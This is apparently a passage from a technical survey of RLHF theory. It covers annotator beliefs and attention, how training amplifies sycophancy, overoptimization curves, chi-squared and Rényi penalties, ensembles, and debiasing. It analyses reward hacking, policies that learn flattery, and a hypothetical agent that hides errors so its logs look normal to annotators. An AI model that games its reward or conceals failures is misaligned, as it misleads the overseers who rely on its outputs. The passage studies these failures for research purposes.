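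Developers don't need the annotators' exact list of features either. A richer list is enough if a linear map translates it into the annotators' features and respects their beliefs, and if the richer model also passes the identifiability test. Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. The hard part would be finding out what annotators believe about work they can't check.

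### Beliefs about what the system can do

Annotators may also see everything and still choose badly because they misjudge what the system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. In the paper's model, the probability that an annotator chooses a piece of behavior is a logistic function of how good its actions would be if the system then followed the policy the annotator imagines. Choices therefore reveal the value of actions under that imagined policy, so we can infer the reward from them only if we know what annotators imagine.

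In this theory, the ideal belief is the one whose choices lead to the best policy that training can produce. If an annotator's estimate of one action's value is off by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − discount factor), which is 10δ at a discount factor of 0.9. The theorem assumes noiseless choices between single actions and a policy that follows all of them. Its proof also assumes that the ideal beliefs match the real action values of the best achievable policy. The definition doesn't guarantee this, because beliefs with the wrong values can still rank the actions correctly.

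A simulation only partly supports the idea. Dandekar and colleagues trained agents in a grid with cliffs, where the agents made a fixed share of their moves at random. When half the moves were random, agents trained with annotators who knew this earned an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 when the annotators assumed perfect control. But when a tenth of the moves were random, agents did better with annotators who assumed perfect control than with those who knew the truth (3.11 against 1.47).

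The researchers also showed that such beliefs influence real people. Before comparing clips of legal driving, one group watched a video of the car driving well and another watched it crash. After filtering left 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015), though the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. For language models, this matters most when annotators judge unfinished work, such as an agent's first steps on a long task, because they have to imagine much more than when they judge a complete answer to a single question.

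### Limited attention

A fluent answer with a subtle error may split annotators 50–50 against a correct one, just as two equally good answers would. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls the second comparison hard because close and the first hard because hidden. The proposed model is

log-odds of choosing y₁ over y₂ = h + a × ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ).

Here a is how much attention the annotator gives the comparison, and h is a default that favors one response regardless of its reward, for instance because of its format. Both can differ from pair to pair. If a is the same for every pair and h is always zero, this is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards on a different scale.

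Differences in attention between pairs can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Annotators find B against C easy to judge and pick B 88% of the time. The other two comparisons are harder, and annotators pick A only 60% of the time in each. B's average win rate is then 64% and A's is 60%, so by the Borda result, a Bradley–Terry fit to balanced comparisons ranks B first. Nash learning would choose A, because A beats both B and C, but a large enough default could make it choose wrongly too.

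A richer reward model can't fix this, because the choices don't contain the missing information. We would see the same 60–40 split with a reward gap of 0.4 and attention of 1, a gap of 4 and attention of 0.1, or no gap and a default of 0.4. If defaults are zero and every comparison gets some attention, we can still tell from the majorities which response in each pair is better, but not by how much.

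Low attention also makes labels less informative. To tell a reward gap of 1 from a gap of −1 with at most a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least 4 labels when attention is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It treats the whole feedback process as a channel of fixed capacity and derives a lower bound on error that more data alone cannot reduce.

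Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes between language models on Chatbot Arena. Even the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores left 4.2% of the total variation unexplained, because the log-odds did not sum to zero around cycles of models. Noise alone would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. A single score per model therefore does not fully explain the votes, but the misfit is small and could also come from combining different users and prompts.

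Response times might provide some of the information that labels lack. In one experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single response time contained some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice contained almost none. Xing recommends recording response times to separate close calls from hidden differences. This may not work, because an annotator who misses a subtle error sees two equally good answers and could take just as long to choose as in a real tie.

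### How training amplifies agreement

Sometimes we know which way annotators lean. Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much of it training adds. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let g(y) be 1 if the response agrees with that belief and 0 if it corrects it. For the exponential tilt,

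new rate of agreement − old rate = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z,

where the covariance is over responses from the reference policy and Z is the average of exp(r/β). This follows directly from the formula for the tilt. The new rate is the average of g × exp(r/β) divided by Z, and subtracting the old rate leaves the covariance divided by Z. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have the higher average of exp(r/β).

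Suppose the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting. At β = 1 the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1.65) / 1.97, or about 0.11, so the trained policy agrees 41% of the time. At β = 0.25 it agrees 76% of the time. If the reference policy almost never agreed, the factor that is 0.3 × 0.7 here would be close to zero, and moderate training would change little. Best-of-N sampling follows a similar formula, but a power of the response's reward rank replaces exp(r/β).

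Only the average rewards of the two groups matter when β is large, but a few extreme scores can dominate when it is small. Suppose correcting always earns 0.5, while 99% of agreeing responses earn 0 and the other 1%, perhaps the most flattering ones, earn 3. Agreement then falls from 30% to 24% at β = 1, but rises to 99% at β = 0.25. A developer who tested only the policy at β = 1 would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

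To measure annotators' bias toward agreement, we can draw one agreeing and one correcting response from the reference policy, take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one, and average over such pairs. If Bradley–Terry holds, this average equals the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses. The gap of 0.5 in the example therefore corresponds to annotators who choose agreement 62% of the time. That modest preference is enough to raise the policy's rate of agreement from 30% to 76%.

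The measure averages log-odds, so it can be negative even when most annotators prefer the agreeing response on most pairs. For example, if annotators pick the agreeing response 55% of the time on nine pairs in ten, but only 5% of the time on the tenth because the falsehood is obvious, the average is slightly negative. When the Bradley–Terry assumption does not hold, the reward gap is still positive if the bias is large compared with the fitted model's errors. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model is off by 2 percentage points on average, a bias of 0.5 guarantees a gap of at least 0.28.

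Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does, they find the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy. Developers can get it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses,

penalty = max( 0, β log(m₁/m₀) ),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting responses. In the first example the penalty is 0.5 at every β, which cancels the bonus for agreement and restores the original 30%. The policy is then only as honest as the reference policy was. The method also requires someone to recognize which prompts contain false beliefs and which responses endorse them, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways it misses.

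Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question, then scored the responses with public reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from. The experiments didn't measure annotators' bias directly, so the higher scores for agreement could also come from errors in the reward models. They also didn't test the penalty, although earlier work had reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

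If people prefer agreement 62% of the time, a policy that agrees with them beats one that corrects them. On the measurement account this is a failure, since annotators misreport which answer is better, but the game account gives no reason to call it one.

### Choices that people do not remember making

In all these models, annotators have stable preferences, even if they apply them to the wrong facts. Research on choice blindness casts doubt on that stability. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then justify their choice. On four trials per person, the justification page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was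 a planet.

These swaps happened after people had chosen, so they would not have affected the original labels. The study shows that annotators' explanations are poor evidence of why they chose, but not that the choices were wrong. The participants' agreement with the labels already in the dataset is more relevant to label quality. They agreed only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

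Wu then trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data after swapping some of the labels at random. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average margin by which a model with 86 million parameters scored the preferred response above the other. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the margin halved when 33% were swapped. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped. Wu reads this as a warning that standard checks miss corrupted data.

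The warning is fair, but the result is partly reassuring because moderate label noise doesn't change which response scores higher. Under Bradley–Terry, swapping a share f of the labels multiplies small reward gaps by 1 − 2f. At f = 25%, this halves the gaps, and a developer could compensate with a smaller β. At f = 50%, the labels contain no information. Best-of-N sampling with the resulting reward model did no better than picking at random, even though the model's scores kept rising with N.

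Errors concentrated on particular pairs do more harm than random ones. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest margins almost destroyed the signal, and annotators seem most likely to get these close calls wrong. AI judges may not solve this problem. Nine of the fifteen that Wu tested almost always objected when told they had chosen the response they had rejected, but under explicit social pressure the typical model abandoned its choice 91% of the time.

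### Bias on an unknown set of prompts

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to prove how much damage systematic errors must do. The setup has two possible worlds. They differ only on a share α of prompts, the hard ones, where the better answer in one world is the worse answer in the other. On a hard prompt, annotators favor the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. Acting as if in the wrong world costs γ on average. The theorem is that, after n comparisons, every learner has regret in at least one of the worlds of at least

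(γ/4) · exp(−n α κ), where κ is about 8ε² when ε is small.

According to a second theorem, if an oracle flags the hard prompts, about log(γ/η) / (2αε²) queries are enough to reduce regret to η. Gaikwad concludes that flagging overcomes the barrier that biased feedback creates.

The two theorems don't show that the oracle helps, because the lower bound shrinks exponentially as comparisons accumulate. With α = 5% and ε = 0.1, the bound falls below 1% of γ after about 800 comparisons, while the method with the oracle needs about 4,600 queries to guarantee that level.

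The setup is also flawed because its two worlds produce identical data. Suppose A is the better answer to a hard prompt in the first world and B is better in the second. In the first world, annotators pick A with probability ½ + ε. In the second, they pick B with probability ½ − ε, so they again pick A with probability ½ + ε. No number of comparisons can distinguish the worlds, and if a mistake adds the same regret in both, the worst-case regret stays at γ/2 or more. Flagging the hard prompts doesn't help, because a flag doesn't show which world is real. The value of κ in the proof would fit annotators who favor the better answer in both worlds, but such annotators are noisy rather than biased.

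Knowing where annotators are unreliable helps if developers can act on it. They can collect better evidence on the flagged prompts, from experts or from annotators who see the full record. If experts are right 60% of the time and one unknown fact settles all the hard prompts, Gaikwad's calculation calls for about 230 expert comparisons on flagged prompts. Without flags, the experts would have to judge about 4,600 prompts to cover that many hard ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies a similar approach that combines many cheap labels from a biased AI judge with fewer from people. Developers can also correct the labels if they know the direction of the bias, as with the penalty for sycophancy. If they have neither better evidence nor a known direction, they can at least keep the policy close to the reference policy on those prompts.

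### How much bias training can tolerate

Feedback doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, and the damage can be proportional to the bias. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M sources of feedback, such as annotators or reward models, that each judge one comparison per round for K rounds. For each source, they add up how far its preference probabilities are from those of an ideal judge, and assume the total is at most ω. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm has total regret of

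√(K/M) + ω,

and no algorithm can do better than the larger of these two terms in the worst case. Regret here is lost win rate against a fixed reference policy, as the ideal judge would score it. Adding sources reduces the first term, which comes from noise, but not the second.

With 10,000 rounds, four sources and ω = 10, the two terms add up to 60, whereas an algorithm that treats the labels as unbiased can have regret of about ω√K, or 1,000. The better algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it is still uncertain about, so that early biases don't distort everything it learns later.

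The result guarantees less when the bias never goes away. If every source is off by 5 percentage points in every round, ω is 0.05 × K, and in the worst case the learner keeps losing about that much per round however long it trains. But a model that falls a few points short of the best possible win rate could still be very good.

The limit on ω must also hold for every policy the learner tries, including those that exploit annotators' mistakes, and this condition is harder to meet. In the CUDA example, annotators correctly judge a policy that logs normally. Once the agent hides errors, half its attempts end in a failure that leaves the same log as stopping after installing the driver. Annotators can then only guess which of the two outcomes is better, although their true returns differ by 6, and the annotators' total error grows with every round.

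## Whether guarantees survive strong optimization

Even if annotators judge well and the reward model predicts their choices accurately, strong optimization can lead the policy to produce responses unlike the ones the annotators compared. Several theorems and a good deal of evidence suggest that a KL penalty is not enough protection, although the greedy-sampling theorem suggests that it is.

### The overoptimization curves

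Gao and colleagues measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In place of human annotators they used a fixed "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the true reward. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimized policies against those, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and then fell while the learned reward kept rising. With d for the square root of the divergence, the curve they fitted for reinforcement learning is

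gain in true reward = d × (a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back to zero when d is e times larger. So if the curve holds that far out, a policy with 7.4 times the divergence of the best one has lost everything it gained.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and its relatives, using GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the shape of the decline is much less certain than the existence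 of a peak. Under the quadratic, the gain disappears at 4 times the divergence where it peaks, instead of 7.4 times.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues supply one for the best gain available. If true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with divergence K that learns from M comparisons gains at most

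σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Both terms are familiar from the reweighting account. K gives the limit on what reweighting can gain, and the logarithm gives the √(log M) growth with data, where 2pM is the most compared responses we can expect to be relevant to one prompt.

Divergence beyond about log(pM) therefore can't increase true reward any further. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, this limit is about 13, and doubling the number of comparisons raises it by only 0.7. The formula fitted their experiments closely (R² of 97% to 99%), both for best-of-N and for tilting. But it gives only an upper bound on true reward, which can fall rather than level off when a policy is pushed past the useful divergence.

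### Why a small average error is not enough

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) gives a simple example of an accurate reward model leading to a bad policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a good response 99.9% of the time and a bad one 0.1% of the time. Good responses have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1, but the reward model scores the bad ones +1. Its mean squared error on samples from the reference policy is only 0.004, and a test on a few hundred samples would probably find nothing wrong.

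Under the exponential tilt, the probability of a bad response rises from 0.3% at β = 1 to 96% at β = 0.1. The reward model is wrong only about the bad responses, but it gives them the highest scores, so training with a small β concentrates probability on them.

The right measure of this danger is a coverage coefficient. For a policy π, let

C(π) = average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses drawn from π.

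The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average error under π ≤ √C(π) × root-mean-square error under π₀.

For the policy at β = 0.1, C(π) is about 915. Multiplying its square root, 30, by the root-mean-square error, 0.063, gives a bound of 1.9, which exactly equals the policy's average error. The policy's KL divergence is only 6.4. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the error depends on the ratio itself, so KL can be moderate even when the reward model's accuracy no longer gives a useful guarantee.

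### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that much overoptimization comes from the algorithm rather than from insufficient information in the data, which no algorithm can overcome. They replace the KL penalty with β C(π), where C(π) is the chi-squared divergence up to a constant.

Let e be the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. Optimization can inflate a policy's score by up to e√C, and the penalty subtracts βC. The penalty works because the difference, e√C − βC, is never more than e²/(4β), however large C gets. A KL penalty gives no such limit, because C can grow exponentially with the KL divergence.

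χPO changes one line of DPO. DPO scores a response by β log z, where z is the response's new probability divided by its reference probability. χPO uses β(z + log z) instead and clips extreme values. It keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, and DPO's method of solving for the reward then fails. With rewards between 0 and 1, the new penalty lets a response's probability grow by a factor of roughly 1 + 1/β at most, compared with exp(1/β) under the KL penalty.

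The table applies both penalties to the example with 0.1% bad responses.

| β | Largest factor, KL | Bad responses, KL | Largest factor, chi-squared | Bad responses, chi-squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 6 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 96% | 11 | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.9% | 21 | 1.8% |

The new penalty would hold back a rare excellent response just as firmly. This is why the guarantee compares the learned policy only with policies that the data cover. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with β chosen to suit the comparison policy π\*, the learned policy's true reward falls short of π\*'s by at most a constant times

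√( C(π\*) × log(N/δ) / n ),

where N is the number of candidate policies and n the number of comparisons. Nothing in the bound requires the data to cover the other policies. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, as it does throughout Bradley–Terry theory, but not with 1/β. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry choices between pairs that the reference policy wrote, and a policy class that contains the best policy under the new objective. Choosing the ideal β also requires knowing C(π\*). Without it, the bound is worse by a factor of √C(π\*).

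Huang and colleagues also prove that plain KL can't match this. In their example, the reference policy gives response A half the time, B and C with probability 1/(2n) each, and D otherwise. A has a reward of 0.5, one of B and C has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have a reward of 0. With n comparisons, the chance that B and C never appear is at least 6%, however large n is, and in that case the data can't show which of them is the good one. If the fitted reward is higher for the wrong one, then with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05 the tilted policy gives that worthless response 96% of the time, even though always answering A was a safe choice that the data covered well.

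This example also explains why DPO training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Here A falls from 50% to 4% and D falls too, because the probability goes to a response that isn't in the dataset.

A larger β would fix the problem on this prompt, but the same β applies to every prompt, and where the best response is only slightly better than the rest, a large β leaves the policy close to the reference. By combining two such prompts, Huang and colleagues show that for any β, with constant probability, DPO trained on n comparisons falls short of always answering A by at least a constant divided by log n. Adding a supervised loss to DPO, a popular remedy, doesn't help. χPO's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves 1/log n but divides 1/√n by about 32.

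They tested both methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with a billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the results. Win rates against a baseline are in percent.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

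In the first row, which is a standard setup for DPO, the difference is within the noise. So χPO didn't produce a clearly better model than well-tuned DPO. It did make bad tuning much less harmful, which matters if developers can't measure the true reward while they tune. Part of χPO's advantage at equal β comes from moving less far from the reference policy.

### How the greedy-sampling guarantee fits in

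The greedy-sampling theorem of Wu and colleagues needs only an ordinary KL penalty. It is compatible with the result just described, despite appearing to contradict it, because the two theorems measure different things and the drawback of using only this penalty is contained in an easily overlooked constant in the greedy theorem.

For a fixed β, greedy sampling has low regret under the penalized objective. The number of comparisons the theorem requires includes the factor (6/β) e^(2/β + 1). With rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is about 120 at β = 1, about 79 billion at β = 0.1, and about 8 × 10^19 at β = 0.05. At the β developers commonly use for DPO, the theorem therefore requires more comparisons than anyone could realistically collect.

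Huang and colleagues measure true reward with no penalty subtracted. To convert a loss in penalized reward to their measure, we add the comparison policy's penalty, β KL(π\*, π₀). For the policy that always answers A, this is 0.69β. Making the total loss small therefore requires a small β, which makes the exponential factor grow rapidly. With n comparisons, the greedy theorem supports a β of about 2/log n but not much smaller, so the loss in true reward shrinks like 1/log n, the same rate as in the lower bound against KL.

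The lower bound also implies that no tighter analysis could replace the exponential factor with a power of 1/β. If one did, developers could shrink β as the data grew and beat the 1/log n rate, which Huang and colleagues prove impossible for this kind of method. But these are worst-case results, and DPO at β = 0.05 did fine after one pass over the data. The theorem is consistent with either success or failure at that strength.

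The problem is worse for the game account. For general preferences, Huang and colleagues construct two situations that are indistinguishable from the data, even though the data cover the winning policy well in both. Any algorithm ends up a fixed distance from the equilibrium in at least one of them. To know that a policy is unbeatable, we need to know how it fares against every rival, including rivals whose responses nobody compared. Wu and colleagues avoid this by applying the KL penalty to the rivals too, which keeps them near the data, but the number of comparisons needed for their guarantee then includes a term of e^(8/β), or about 5.5 × 10^34 at β = 0.1.

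### When rewards have heavy tails

So far the learned rewards have had a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that without one, the learned reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays tiny, if extreme scores are common enough.

Suppose the reference policy produces a response scoring above t with probability e^(−√t). Moving a small share q of the policy's probability onto those responses raises the average score by about qt, while the KL divergence is at most about q√t. Setting q = 0.1/√t keeps the divergence under 0.1, but the gain is 0.1√t, which grows without limit as t increases.

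| Score t | Share of responses moved | Gain in average score | KL divergence | Rényi divergence, order 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.09 | 86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.10 | 982 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 | 0.10 | 9,977 |

With an exponential tail, where the probability of a score above t is e^(−t), the same trick gains 0.1 however large t is. A heavy tail falls off more slowly than that. With heavy-tailed rewards, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every β, so the exponential tilt doesn't exist and the penalized objective has no maximum.

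The policies in the table are almost indistinguishable from the reference policy. If the extreme scores are errors, users gain almost nothing from training, even though the measured reward rises sharply. A low KL divergence therefore doesn't show that a rise in reward reflects a real improvement.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence of some order α above 1,

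D_α(π, π₀) = log( average of (π/π₀)^(α − 1) over responses from π ) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is log C(π), the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, so this remedy is closely related to the chi-squared penalty. The last column of the table shows that policies with the same KL divergence differ by thousands of units in Rényi divergence, because a huge probability ratio can make the Rényi divergence large even when the policy rarely gives that response.

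A limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the average score. At order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps it at √C(π) times the root-mean-square score under the reference policy. With the tail in the example, a divergence of 1 allows an average score of at most 8.1, where the reference policy averages 2. The theory of Zhang and colleagues assumes that, for some constants k and θ,

probability that |r| ≥ t is at most 2 exp( −(t/k)^θ ).

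Normal rewards have θ = 2, exponential rewards have θ = 1, and the example has θ = ½. Power laws have heavier tails than any θ allows, so the theory does not cover them. Under this assumption, the average score from best-of-N sampling grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ), ignoring constant factors. For N = 1,000, this expression is about 2.6 with normal tails and 48 with θ = ½.

In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the learned and true rewards closer together than KL did. They made the tails heavy on purpose or attacked the reward model by searching for high-scoring token strings, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary reward models have this problem. Developers can also clip the scores, which bounds the rewards but brings back the factor of exp(range/β). Capping the learned reward also doesn't guarantee anything about the true one, since even a modest gain in the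 learned reward can be an error.

### Pessimistic ensembles

The chi-squared guarantee requires the reference policy to have written the responses that annotators compared. Many developers train on public data instead. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a pool of models including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method for this case, called PEPO:

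1. Split the comparisons into several separate sets.
2. Train a DPO-style policy on each, using small add-on weights so that this stays cheap. A shift in the loss makes each policy slightly less confident than DPO would be.
3. Give each response the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns it, after a correction that puts them on a common scale, and rescale.

If one policy gives a response 60% of the time and another gives it 2% of the time, the system sets its probability to 2% before rescaling. Nobody can compute the rescaling sum over all responses, but rejection sampling makes it unnecessary. The system draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest that any policy assigns it, divided by the drawing policy's own. Prompts on which the policies disagree take longer to answer because the system rejects more draws.

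Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs the data to cover only one good policy. Their proof is for the tabular case, which treats every prompt and response as a separate item, so data about one gives no information about similar ones. Language models do generalize across similar prompts and responses, but PEPO also did better than DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion.

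There are several ways to combine an ensemble. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ones approximate a single formula,

pessimistic reward = −β log( average of exp(−r/β) over the ensemble ).

A large β gives the ensemble's mean, and a β near zero gives its minimum. Suppose eight reward models score a response 2 and two score it −1. The mean is 1.4, and the formula gives 0.43 at β = 1 and −0.84 at β = 0.1. Another popular rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. It agrees with the formula when scores are normally distributed, but here at β = 0.1 it would give less than −5, far below the lowest score in the ensemble.

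Every version of the ensemble method relies on disagreement among the reward models. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier findings that the members of an ensemble can fail in the same way. If all annotators overrate a confident falsehood, every reward model trained on their choices will probably overrate it too, and using the lowest score won't help.

### Labeling the responses that optimization would favor

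Instead of distrusting the reward model where it lacks data, developers can collect the missing data. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a developer who has a cheap judge, such as another language model, and can afford a limited number of expert labels to correct it before training. They prove that

regret ≤ (1/(2β)) × coverage factor × variance of the remaining error on the labeled distribution.

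The coverage factor is the largest ratio between a response's probability under any policy that training might produce and its chance of being picked for labeling. To minimize the worst case, the developer should consider the policies that would result from every reward the experts might plausibly have, and pick each response for labeling in proportion to the highest probability that any of those policies gives it. The paper calls this envelope sampling. In practice, the developer trains a policy against the uncorrected judge, draws responses from it, and keeps the rarer ones more often.

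In the example with 0.1% bad responses, suppose there are 1,000 bad responses, each with a probability of one in a million, and each label corrects the judge only on the response it belongs to. By the paper's theorem, about 20,000 labels on envelope samples correct all the errors with 95% probability. With samples from the reference policy, 1.8 million labels still leave enough errors that the policy trained at β = 0.05 gives a bad response nearly every time. Real judges can learn from similar examples, so the difference should be smaller in practice. Still, in experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with ordinary samples did not.

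The method assumes that the experts' true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's. Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that developers typically can't verify this. The two rewards could differ by more than the assumed distance on responses that the envelope rarely samples.

### Removing a bias from the reward

Developers often know what a reward model overrates, and length is the usual example. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to train the reward only on features of the text unrelated to the known bias. They assume that hidden factors generate the text in a way that can be inverted, and that changes in length shift the probability of everything that depends on the length-related factors. Under these assumptions, two different lengths are enough to recover the remaining factors, up to a relabeling that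 loses no information, and a reward trained on those factors can't respond to length.

The theorem treats any factor that is statistically dependent on length as spurious. If longer answers really are more complete, it also excludes completeness.

When developers don't know the bias, Ng and colleagues rely on differences between annotators. If each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of a few factors, and annotators vary enough, their method can recover the factors that all annotators share. These are the genuine factors if every annotator cares about all the genuine ones and no spurious factor appeals to everyone. If all annotators liked flattery, for example, the method would treat flattery as a genuine value.

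Even a successful correction can make the policy worse in another way. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model with an added length penalty. Responses got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident, and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

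A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose 40% of the reference policy's responses are short and confident in tone, 40% are long and hedged, 10% are long and confident, and 10% are short and hedged. The reward model wrongly adds one point for length and one for confidence. At β = 1, the trained policy is confident 61% of the time. If the developer removes only the length bonus, it is confident 73% of the time, because that bonus had favored long responses, which are usually hedged. A penalty for sycophancy could have similar side effects.

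Standard tests do not detect when a correction has moved the problem elsewhere or lowered the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish such a correction from a successful one, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. This is because the harm is in the trained policy's responses, which differ from those in the set. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 30 published methods for removing biases and found that none came with the evidence needed to rule out substitution.

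Their remedy is to optimize a policy against the corrected reward, starting from at least two different reference policies, and then measure the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of its responses. They prove that testing on the policy's own responses can separate the three outcomes, provided the developer also tracks the feature that the optimization pressure moved to.

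## Whether guarantees extend to new situations and to what the model pursues

Measuring a policy's own responses, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, shows how it behaves on the prompts a developer tries. Users will send other prompts, and a policy that passes every test may still have learned something other than what its developers meant to teach.

### From training prompts to new ones

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, isolate the effect of training on only n prompts. They assume that developers know the true reward of every response, so their theorem involves no annotators or reward model. The true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and each possible policy is the reference policy exponentially tilted by a weighted sum of the same features. Training adjusts the policy's weights to maximize the penalized reward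 on the n prompts. The theorem bounds how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one on new prompts from the same distribution.

The proof uses algorithmic stability. A training method is stable if swapping one of the n training prompts for another changes the policy's value on any prompt by at most a small amount τ. The policy's average value on its training prompts then differs from its average on new ones by at most τ log n + 1/√n, ignoring constants. A method whose policy memorized good answers to the training prompts and answered all others badly would not be stable, because swapping out a prompt would ruin the policy's answer to it.

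Stability depends on which features the training prompts cover. Suppose one feature records whether a response deletes the user's files. If the possible responses to each training prompt never differ in this feature, training gives no information about its weight. Li and colleagues therefore assume feature coverage, meaning that as n grows, the part of any response's features outside the directions the training prompts cover shrinks toward zero. If 0.1% of prompts involve deleting files, 10,000 prompts should include about ten that do.

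Under this condition, the regret of the fitted policy is of order 1/√n, up to logarithms. Under the stronger condition that every direction in feature space varies enough on average, the true weights are very likely the only solution that training can settle on once n exceeds a number roughly proportional to d. This makes sense because developers know the rewards exactly, so the true weights are optimal on every prompt and there is no noise to fit. The 1/√n rate may be too pessimistic, because one part of the bound only measures whether the n sampled prompts happen to be easier or harder than average, and it would be there even for a perfect policy.

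Li and colleagues also cover training that stops after T steps. The bound is about T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2) for gradient ascent, which uses all n prompts at every step, and T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2) for the stochastic version, which uses a sample of them. Ignoring constants, the first term falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps of gradient ascent or 100 million steps of the stochastic version, while the second term does so with only 100 prompts.

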